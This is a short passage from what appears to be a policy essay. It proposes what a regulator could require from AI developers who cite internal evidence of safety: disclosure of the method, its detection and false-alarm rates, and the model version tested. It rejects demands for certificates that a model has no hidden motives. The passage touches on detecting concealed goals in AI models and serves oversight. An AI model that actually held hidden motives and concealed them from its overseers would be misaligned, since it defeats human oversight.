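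A regulator could require developers that cite internal evidence in a safety claim to disclose the method, its detection and false-alarm rates on known cases, and the version of the model they tested. It shouldn't require a complete mechanistic explanation or a certificate that a model has no hidden motives. Nobody can currently produce either, so requiring them would amount to a ban or, more likely, reward companies for paperwork that looks impressive.
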